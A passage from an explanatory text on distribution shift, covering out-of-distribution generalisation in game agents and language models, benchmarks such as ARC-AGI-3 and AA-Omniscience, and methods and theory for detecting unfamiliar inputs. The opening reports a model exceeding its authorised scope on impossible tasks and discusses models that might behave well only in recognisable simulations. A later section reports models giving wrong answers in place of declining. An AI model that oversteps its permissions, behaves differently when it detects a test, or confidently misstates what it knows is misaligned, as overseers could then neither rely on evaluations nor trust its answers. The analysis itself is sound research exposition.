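The main reply is that modern systems train on a far wider range of situations than the CoinRun agents did, so a rule that works across all of them is more likely to be the intended one. The moved-coin results support this for small agents. For language models, the programs behind chatbots, OpenAI offers some evidence from 2026. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, the company built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when given a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when run without its usual production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

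The fall from 48% to zero is a large improvement and shows that developers can change this behaviour. But OpenAI designed the test around a kind of failure it already knew about, much as a developer might design training levels around the coin's position. By the 3/n rule, even 100 independent cases without a violation would be compatible with a true violation rate of 3%. The result would be better evidence about unforeseen situations if the test cases were unlike anything used to train the model.

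The earlier model's high score also supports the original argument. OpenAI had already released that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and users could not have predicted from its conduct on everyday tasks that it would overstep so often on impossible ones.

The dispute is therefore about whether broad training varies the thing that will change. A language model's training can include high-stakes situations in the form of written accounts and simulations. If the model responds to a simulation as it would to the real event, practice should carry over. If it can tell them apart, it might learn to behave well only in simulations, just as the CoinRun agents learned to go to the place where the coin had always been. More simulations of the same recognisable kind would not correct this.

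### What counts as unfamiliar to a language model

Anyone can list the coin positions in CoinRun's training levels, but outsiders can't inspect the training data of the leading language models because the developers don't disclose it. If a model solves a problem that looks new, it may have worked out the solution or trained on a close variant. If it fails, the problem may be far from its training data or just difficult.

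Whether a prompt counts as out-of-distribution depends on how one measures similarity, so even complete access to the training data wouldn't settle it. Almost every long prompt is new word for word, but its language, subject and format may all be familiar. A request for a sonnet about a tax form, for example, combines two common things in an uncommon way.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided the problem of hidden data by training small language models from scratch on puzzles of their own. They wanted to know whether chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, works outside the training distribution. They begin with a theoretical bound:

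error on new cases ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Here B is the largest possible loss on one case, n is the number of training examples, and the bound is meant to hold with probability 1 − δ. The distance Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of cases. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no cases in common.

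The bound allows more error as Δ grows. Since no loss can exceed B, the bound gives no useful limit once Δ reaches one half. If the test contains only combinations that never occurred in training, Δ is 1, and the bound is compatible with anything from perfect performance to total failure. The case for the paper's conclusion therefore depends on its experiments.

### Letter puzzles with known training data

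The puzzles use strings of letters and two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A two-step puzzle requires two operations in a row, and the models learned to write the intermediate string before the answer. The table shows how often the models' answers were exactly right.

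| Combinations in training | Combination tested | Intermediate steps | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the test | Any of those trained | 100% | 100% |
| All except "alphabet, alphabet" | Alphabet, alphabet | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except "move, move" | Move, move | 100% | 0.01% |
| Only "alphabet, move" | Move, alphabet | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, the models got the first step right and then followed the most similar combination from their training. Given APPLE, a model like this would correctly write NCCYR, then move the first letter to the end to get CCYRN. The correct answer is APPLE, because shifting each letter 13 places twice brings it back to where it started.

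The last row shows the opposite mistake, a correct answer with incorrect steps. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model could write the steps for the familiar order and still get the answer right. An assessor who checked only answers would have reported 100%, while one who also required correct steps would have reported zero.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to return to four. Inserting a meaningless symbol into a puzzle caused errors too. But the models quickly learned an unseen combination when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the training data. Like the result with the moved coins, this supports the view that a little relevant variety in training can help a lot, though here it restored a skill rather than a goal.

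In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke criticises an early version of the study. He objects that its puzzles need only computation, whereas real reasoning involves choosing between approaches and abandoning one that is wrong. He also argues that a model with about 600,000 adjustable numbers is too small to represent modern reasoning models, and that the study never compares its models with people, who also struggle outside their own fields.

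Zhao and colleagues' published experiments now partly answer the objection about size. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and found similar failures. They also further trained two existing language models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, on the puzzles and saw similar trends. The comparison with people matters for deciding whether models "really" reason, but it matters less to an operator who needs to know when a system will fail.

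The objection to the puzzles themselves is stronger. Two operations allow only four two-step combinations, so a model in the main experiment saw three at most. Training on so few does little to teach a model that any two operations can be combined, just as training with the coin in a fixed position did little to teach the game agents to seek it. A model trained on millions of varied tasks might learn the general rule. The study shows convincingly that a model can write fluent steps and get a perfect held-out score, yet fail completely on a slightly different puzzle. But these puzzles are too limited to support its broader claim that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "mirage" outside the training distribution.

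### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100%

Another approach is to give existing models tasks that are meant to be new to everyone. ARC-AGI-3, a test from ARC Prize, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the aim, and then plan. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%, while people could solve every game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) described the test as the only general one for agents that AI had not yet largely solved.

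| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models at launch | under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports the perfect score in November, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's figures for both setups.

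In the standard setup, a model can carry only its own notes from one request to the next. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 17.5% in the standard setup to 98.0% in the adapted one.

OpenAI had found the same effect in July. Its researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, did so badly on these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, after the two changes, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. A low score on an unfamiliar task may therefore reflect how testers connected the model to the task, as well as what the model can do.

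However, the setup doesn't explain most of the rise, since scores in the standard setup also went from under 1% to 70.3%. Some of this increase could come from developers preparing for a known test. ARC Prize makes solutions harder to memorise by scoring models on games separate from its public ones, but a developer could still create thousands of similar games and train a model on them. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that earlier tests in the series became vulnerable to overfitting as more training data targeted them. Without access to the training data, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from such practice and how much from a more general ability to learn.

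There is good evidence that the models learned more than fixed solutions. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. The model also wrote compact notes on each game's objects, rules and controls, and used them to plan. Even if it had practised on similar games, it still had to work out the rules of these.

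This is real generalisation to new games within a familiar type. An operator whose tasks resemble such games can ignore whether the model acquired the ability from broad training or deliberate practice, but the difference matters for tasks that nobody has prepared for. ARC Prize notes that its games are deterministic and have fixed aims, unlike much of the real world, and says that solving them does not prove general intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, called the September result impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key open question is how robust the ability is.

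A test built after a model's training has ended would give a better answer, as new photographs did for image classifiers. Developers cannot prepare for such a test before the first scores come out. But ARC-AGI-3 shows that these scores can also mislead if the setup prevents a model from using abilities it already has. ARC Prize now tests each new model in both setups, which helps separate the two effects.

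### Whether models admit what they don't know

Failures on unfamiliar tasks would do less damage if models reliably recognised them and declined to answer. One source of evidence is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge across many fields by the firm Artificial Analysis. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, the hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

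The rate covers only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of those questions, not 59% of all questions. For the rest, it declined to answer or gave a partial answer.

At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers to about 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, instead of declining to answer, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate was 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Google's models guessed much less often, with rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, according to 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026).

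A model can evidently do well on new games without this kind of caution, since GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in the adapted setup. Knowledge doesn't guarantee caution either. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the current test, at 79%, and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is that 12% as a share of the 21% it didn't get right, or a little over half.

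Users mostly see the answers a model gives, and a low hallucination rate does not always mean those answers are more likely to be right. In November 2025, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5, and 16% and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Excluding partial answers, GPT-5 was right on about 44% of the questions it attempted and Claude 4.5 Haiku on about 42%, although Claude 4.5 Haiku declined far more often. The share for Claude Fable 5.2 is about 87%, because its factual knowledge is much broader.

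Many tests encourage guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer costs nothing, a model gains by guessing even when its chance p of being right is tiny. AA-Omniscience deducts a point for a wrong answer, so the expected score from guessing is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

and guessing pays only if p is above one half. For a medical question, where a wrong answer could do far more harm than a right one does good, the threshold should be higher.

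Developers can reduce guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The later rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that guessing increased, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy. It also found little sign that models had memorised the public questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points.

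But all these questions ask for facts. A model that answers "I don't know" when asked for a date may still attempt an unfamiliar task without warning. The letter-puzzle models wrote out their steps as usual when given a new combination, and the CoinRun agents' behaviour gave no sign that the coin had moved. An operator can test for such warnings only on tasks that someone has thought to include.

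## Detecting single inputs unlike the training data

Since a model may give no warning of its own when it meets something new, developers can add a separate check. An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it is, and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold:

flag x if S(x) ≥ λ

Here S(x) is the score and λ is the threshold. The system can then decline to answer or pass the case to a person. A detector needs no labels, so in principle it could flag the first Portuguese message when the Lisbon office opens. But its developers have to build it before they have the inputs it is meant to catch.

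### AUROC and the false-positive rate

Researchers test a detector on a mix of familiar inputs and inputs from another source. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. This is the same measure as the AUC of the sepsis alarm.

The other common measure, the false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95), uses a fixed threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used benchmark that sets the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs. FPR95 is then the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags by mistake. Some papers instead set the threshold to let 95% of familiar inputs through, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also get through. Lower is better under both definitions, but an operator can set the threshold in advance only under the second, because it requires no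 unfamiliar inputs.

A detector can have a good AUROC but a poor FPR95. If the scores for inputs like the training data and the scores for inputs unlike it follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 95% corresponds to an FPR95 of about 25%, and reducing the FPR95 to 5% requires an AUROC of 99%.

### Why most flags are false when unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose that one message in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar messages and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are unfamiliar and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar messages. Only 95 of the 5,090 flags are right, so about 98% are false. In general,

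share of flags that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, t is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of familiar inputs that it flags.

Staff would have to check about 54 flagged messages to find one unfamiliar message. For half of the flags to be right, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of familiar messages. Raising the threshold reduces false flags, but it also causes the detector to miss more unfamiliar messages.

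The same detector's flags are right much more often after a large shift. If a fifth of the mail is unfamiliar, about 83% of them are right. AUROC doesn't depend on π, so an operator can't work out from a published AUROC alone how many of the flags will be false.

### Five ways to compute the score

Most detectors reuse a classifier that the developers have already trained. The second-to-last layer of such a network outputs a list of numbers, called features, for each picture. The last layer turns the features into one number for each class, called a logit. The network predicts the class with the largest logit.

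The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016. The softmax formula turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The detector flags an input if the highest probability the network assigns to any class is low. This assumes that the network spreads its probability across classes when an input is unfamiliar. But a network trained only to tell cats from dogs has to divide all its probability between those two classes, even for a picture of an aeroplane, and it may give most of it to one of them.

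The energy score uses the overall size of the logits, which the softmax formula discards:

E(x) = −ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

The energy method treats inputs with higher energy as less familiar. Suppose a picture of a cat gives logits of 10 for cat and 2 for dog, and a picture of an aeroplane gives 4 for cat and −4 for dog. The difference is 8 in both cases, so the softmax probability of "cat" is 99.97% for both pictures. Their energies are about −10 and −4, so an energy threshold between these values separates them. The method assumes that unfamiliar inputs produce smaller logits, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

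Other detectors work with the features. The Mahalanobis method calculates the average feature list μ_c for each class c and a matrix Σ that describes how the features spread around these averages. The score for an input with features e(x) is its squared distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for the spread:

M(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

If the features normally vary by 1 unit in one direction and 10 in another, a departure of 5 units in the first direction adds 25 to the score, while the same departure in the second adds only 0.25. This method assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and that unfamiliar inputs fall outside all the clouds.

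The nearest-neighbour method doesn't assume any particular shape. It scales each feature list to length 1, giving u(x), and measures the distance to the k-th closest training example:

D(x) = ‖u(x) − u(x₍k₎)‖

The detector assumes only that unfamiliar inputs fall where training examples are sparse, but it has to store the features of the training examples and search them for every new input.

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately on the same task. Its members can disagree, and the disagreement can serve as a score. Let H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, which measures how undecided a set of probabilities is. Then

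disagreement = H(average of the members' probabilities) − average of the members' H

If two networks each give a picture even odds of being a cat or a dog, both terms are 1 bit and the disagreement is zero. If one is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog", the disagreement is 1 bit. The method assumes that training makes the members agree on familiar inputs but lets them differ on others. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 fit this assumption well, disagreeing far more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. But the copies of FourCastNet trained without strong storms all underestimated Hurricane Lee.

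### Generative models that preferred house numbers

A seemingly more direct approach is to learn the distribution of the inputs themselves. A generative model can learn a density p(x), also called a likelihood, which is high where training inputs are common. A detector could then flag inputs with a low density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that likelihood can fail completely as a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of things like dogs, trucks and horses, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. Likelihood is usually measured in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, and the house numbers averaged 2.39. Each picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the model gave a typical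 house number a likelihood roughly 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 picture.

After training on images of clothing, Glow also gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. Two other types of generative model made the same errors, and averaging five copies of Glow didn't help. The effect ran in only one direction, as a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

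Part of the explanation is that the house numbers are simpler. Suppose that a model has learned that some measurement follows a bell curve around zero. New data that all lie very close to zero will have a higher average density than the training data, even though they obviously come from somewhere else. Nalisnick and colleagues found that house numbers relate to CIFAR-10 in much this way. Their pixel values have about the same average and a smaller variance, and for two sets with equal averages,

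average log p(new) − average log p(old) ≈ ½ Tr[ ∇² log p × (C_new − C_old) ]

where C is the matrix of variances and covariances of the pixels, and ∇² log p is the curvature of the log density. Near a peak the curvature is negative, so data with a smaller variance have a higher likelihood. Making pictures greyer raised their likelihood, and the highest likelihoods of all went to pictures of a single plain colour.

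*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found the same pattern across 12 data sets: the more complex a picture, the lower its likelihood. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) explains this with a standard identity. If new inputs come from a distribution q, then

average log p(x) = −KL(q‖p) − H(q)

KL(q‖p) measures how badly the model p fits the new inputs, and H(q) measures how varied they are. Inputs with little variety can have a high average likelihood under the model even when it fits them badly.

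A model trained on CIFAR-10 can assign house numbers a high likelihood yet never produce them, because likelihood is a probability density, and probability is density multiplied by volume. A region with 1,000 times the density of another but only a billionth of its volume has a millionth of its probability. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore recommends flagging an input if its likelihood is unusually high or low compared with those of the model's own samples. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) estimates the number of directions in which a picture could vary and remain plausible under the model. Simple pictures have few such directions and so occupy very little volume. The paper's detector accepts an input only if both this number and the likelihood are high.

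Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, disagree with the typicality account and attribute the failures to errors in the learned density. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, give a possible source of such errors. Models like Glow learn how neighbouring pixels relate, and these relationships are similar in many kinds of picture. Changing the design to favour the content of the picture improved detection.

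If errors in the density cause the problem, better models might solve it, but so far they have not done so for raw pixels. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) reports that even for diffusion models, a newer type, the choice of training set has surprisingly little effect on which data sets get the highest likelihoods. *Resultant* (2024) calls the fundamental cause unresolved.

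Even a perfect density would leave a gap, as Bayes' rule shows. If familiar inputs have density p(x) and unfamiliar ones q(x), then

P(unfamiliar | x) = π q(x) / (π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x))

A detector that uses only p(x) cannot compare it with q(x), the density of the unfamiliar inputs. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that likelihood is the best possible score if unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly, because q(x) is then constant and only p(x) matters. But pictures spread uniformly over all possible pixel values would look like random noise. House numbers are concentrated among simple, smooth pictures, so q(x) is very high there.

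Likelihood does better on features. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on the features that existing networks extract from ImageNet pictures, and tested them on four other collections. With features from DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million unlabelled pictures, the average AUROC was 93.2%. With features from another network, MAE, the average was 63.8%, and the AUROC on one collection was 41%, worse than guessing. The nearest-neighbour method scored 93.1% on the DINOv2 features, so most of the success seems to come from the features rather than the likelihood.

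### Obvious and subtle differences on the benchmarks

OpenOOD separates near inputs, which resemble the training classes in content or appearance, from far inputs, which differ more (Genç et al., 2026, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*). For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10's ten categories, the near inputs show other objects, such as bottles and apples, and the far inputs are digits, textures and scenes. The table gives AUROCs from OpenOOD v1.5. ASH, one of the methods listed, removes or simplifies most of the feature values before scoring.

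| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

No method is best on every benchmark. ASH is the best of the five on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, near inputs are much harder than far ones for every method to detect. Part of that gap exists because the benchmark's designers sorted the ImageNet collections into near and far by how hard they were to detect. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 76% means that catching 95% of the unfamiliar inputs requires flagging about three-quarters of the familiar ones.

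Recent methods score higher, but they still detect near inputs less well than far ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. With ImageNet as the familiar set, its method has an AUROC of 96.7% and an FPR95 of 18% on textures, compared with 84.2% and 61% on NINCO, one of the near collections. CLIP trained on a vast range of web pictures, so "unfamiliar" here means only outside ImageNet's categories. *RankOOD* (2025) compared 34 methods and reported the best near result for one set of small pictures, but its AUROC was only half a percentage point higher than the next best method's.

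Newer benchmarks go beyond everyday photographs. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) includes OpenMIBOOD, a collection of medical benchmarks, and adds an "extreme" group to the near and far ones. Because most detectors were designed for everyday photographs, the researchers retuned the settings for each benchmark, using sample unfamiliar inputs where applicable. OpenOOD also allows tuning with such samples, taken from categories that don't appear in the final test. An operator preparing for an unknown shift has no such samples, so these scores may be somewhat optimistic.

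*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) tested a shift closer to one an operator might meet. Almansour and Tonguz trained a network to classify aerial photographs from one collection, then gave it another collection showing the same kinds of scene. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Six detectors, including softmax and Mahalanobis, had AUROCs of only 71% to 77%, with FPR95 between 83% and 88%. Tests on groups of pictures generally detected the shift better.

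### What theory rules out

The weak results on near inputs have a theoretical counterpart. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when it is possible to learn a detector from familiar data alone. They combine its errors into one number:

risk = (1 − α) × (error rate on familiar inputs) + α × (share of unfamiliar inputs missed)

where α is the weight on unfamiliar inputs. Detection is learnable for a given set of possible situations if some training procedure gets ever closer to the lowest achievable risk in all of them as the training data grow.

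Fang and colleagues prove that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap in any way, no method that learns only from familiar inputs can be guaranteed to approach the lowest possible risk. Suppose, for example, that half of the familiar inputs are red and half are blue, and that the unfamiliar inputs are either all red or all blue. The risk is the average of two error rates: the share of familiar inputs flagged and the share of unfamiliar inputs missed. If the unfamiliar inputs are red, the best rule is to flag everything red, which has a risk of 25%. If they are blue, the same rule has a risk of 75%. Flagging everything, or nothing, has a risk of 50% in both cases. Any rule's risk averages 50% over the two cases, so in at least one of them it is 25 points or more above the best. More training data can't help, because it contains only familiar inputs, which are the same in both cases.

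Detection can still fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, because any finite set of training examples has gaps. A new input in a gap could be an ordinary case that the sample missed or something truly different. Fang and colleagues show that, for detectors built from a standard type of neural network, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Small digital pictures meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,400 possible ones. The results are more encouraging when the familiar data come from a limited set of distributions and the unfamiliar pictures differ clearly in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

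Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition. Uniform learnability requires a single sample size that is large enough for every situation under consideration. Under non-uniform learnability, the procedure may decide for itself when it has enough data, and some situations may need far more than others. Even then, a lack of overlap is not enough, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But several extra assumptions make detection possible:

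| Assumption, besides no overlap | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| A sufficiently smooth density for either group | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| A convex familiar region (no holes or dents) | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
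| A convex familiar region, with a density | Yes | No |

The minimum-distance assumption is the easiest to picture. If every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one, the detector can accept everything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region. This is close to the nearest-neighbour method and helps explain why such methods can work on obviously different inputs. Keeping false alarms rare can still require an enormous number of examples. Dividing a region into ten steps along each direction gives 100 cells in two dimensions and ten billion in ten dimensions, and image networks often use hundreds of features.

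The refinement makes the theory less bleak, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have such helpful properties. But an operator can't measure how far today's inputs are from ones that haven't arrived yet, and when the differences are subtle, that distance may be close to zero.

### The objection that detectors measure the wrong thing

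Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better tuning can't fix the failures of the common scores, because none of them measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. Softmax and energy scores measure how strongly a network favours its known classes, and the Mahalanobis score measures whether an input's features are unusual.

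In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Telling cats from trucks doesn't require the features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the network hadn't learned them. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis method detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, where 50% is chance.

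To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, although a real detector never has the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even with features from a very large version of DINOv2, the classifier wrongly ranked more than 5% of pairs of familiar and unfamiliar examples on a hard test. Real detectors did worse, partly because they are built without knowing which features to use. Selecting the most useful directions in feature space improved the Mahalanobis method by more than ten points on average, but the best directions for one unfamiliar collection worked less well for others.

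Scores based on a network's uncertainty can flag familiar inputs and miss unfamiliar ones. An ImageNet photograph that shows several objects is familiar, but the network may be unsure which one to name. A striped texture belongs to none of the network's classes, yet networks were as confident about stripes as about ordinary pictures. Across 14 networks, the average FPR95 of such scores was over 60%. Li and colleagues count familiar inputs as the positives, so this figure means that the detectors missed more than 60% of unfamiliar inputs while flagging 5% of familiar ones. If one input in 1,000 were unfamiliar, more than 99% of the flagged inputs would be familiar.

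The usual remedies have drawbacks. Training the network to be unsure about a collection of unrelated pictures improved detection on most tests, but lowered accuracy by more than ten points on altered versions of familiar pictures. Adding an "anything else" class helped only when its examples resembled the unfamiliar inputs that came later. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers in this class could recognise bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. Training an ensemble on more data of the familiar kind can even make detection worse, because the data then constrain the members' predictions more and they can disagree less.

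However, results that Ding and colleagues published three months earlier show that detectors can work well on obviously different pictures if the features come from a good network. Li and colleagues accept that broad training helps but deny that it removes the underlying problem. In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) found that classifiers tend to make mistakes on inputs whose features have a low probability. A score can therefore help predict errors even if it is a poor test of where an input came from.

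The objection seems to us a good argument against relying on a detector to catch subtle changes, but a weaker one against using a detector at all. A softmax score takes a fraction of a millisecond to compute, and it will catch some of the inputs that are clearly unlike the training data.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Most operators care less about whether an input is unlike the training data than about whether the system will get it wrong. An object that belongs to none of the known classes will always be misclassified, because every available answer is wrong. But a familiar object in new conditions may still be classified correctly, even though the input is unlike the training data.

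Suppose a detector flagged every aerial photograph from the new collection and no others, and half of the incoming photographs were new. The network misclassifies 15.6% of the new photographs and 1.8% of the old ones, so the detector would flag about 90% of the errors. But the network would have classified 84% of the flagged photographs correctly, so an operator who discarded them all would lose far more right answers than wrong ones.

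A harder version of OpenOOD deals with this by changing what counts as familiar. It adds ImageNetV2, corrupted pictures and pictures in unusual styles. Detectors are not supposed to flag any of these, because the objects still belong to known classes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues reason that a person wouldn't call a blurred dog an unknown object. The AUROC of most detectors on near inputs fell by more than ten points, and that of the softmax score fell from 76% to 61%. The classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 54%, so a flag that the benchmark counts as a false alarm may still mark a wrong answer.

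Li and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in a language task. Their model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and was 96% accurate on its own test set. They then gave it sentence pairs from a different collection, SNLI. Detectors based on uncertainty missed more than 95% of these pairs. But SNLI has the same task and the same three possible answers, so the model may have been confident because it could do the task. A detection score alone doesn't show whether the model was confident and right or confident and wrong.

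An operator who wants to predict errors should therefore test how well the score does so on labelled cases from several shifts. The score still won't detect a concept shift, such as the company's decision to count newsletters as spam, because it depends only on the input and the trained model.

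## Detecting a shift in a stream of cases

A detector that scores one input at a time can't detect when ordinary inputs start to arrive in unusual proportions. If spam rises from a tenth of the mail to half, each message may still look familiar. To find such a change, an operator has to look at many cases together. They can compare a batch of recent inputs with the training data, which requires no labels. They can also keep a running count of errors, which requires labels but measures what the operator cares about.

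### Comparing a batch of inputs with the training data

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) tested the first approach on pictures. They used two-sample tests, which calculate how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance if two sets of numbers came from the same distribution. These tests work well when each case is a single number, but even a tiny colour picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the researchers first reduced each picture to a shorter list.

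The best method overall used the probabilities that an existing classifier assigns to its ten classes. For each class, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two curves:

Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

where F(z) is the share of pictures to which the classifier gives a probability of at most z for that class. Ten tests provide ten opportunities for a false alarm. To keep the overall chance of one at 5% or less, the team required each test to be significant at the 0.5% level, a precaution called the Bonferroni correction.

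They applied ten kinds of artificial shift to handwritten digits and to CIFAR-10, including noise, rotation and the removal of pictures from one class. For four of the methods, the table gives the share of shifts each one detected. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input, and an untrained one was enough here.

| Method | 10 new pictures | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
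| Classifier probabilities, one test per class | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Untrained autoencoder, one joint test | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Raw pixels, one test per pixel | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Second classifier trained to tell old pictures from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The result is convenient for operators, who already have the classifier. But detection rates for individual shifts differed widely from the averages. With 100 pictures, the best method detected 82% of large shifts and 14% of small ones. Even with 10,000, it found only 54% of the small ones. Removing pictures from one class, a form of label shift, was especially hard to detect, with a rate of 7% for 200 pictures and 70% for 10,000.

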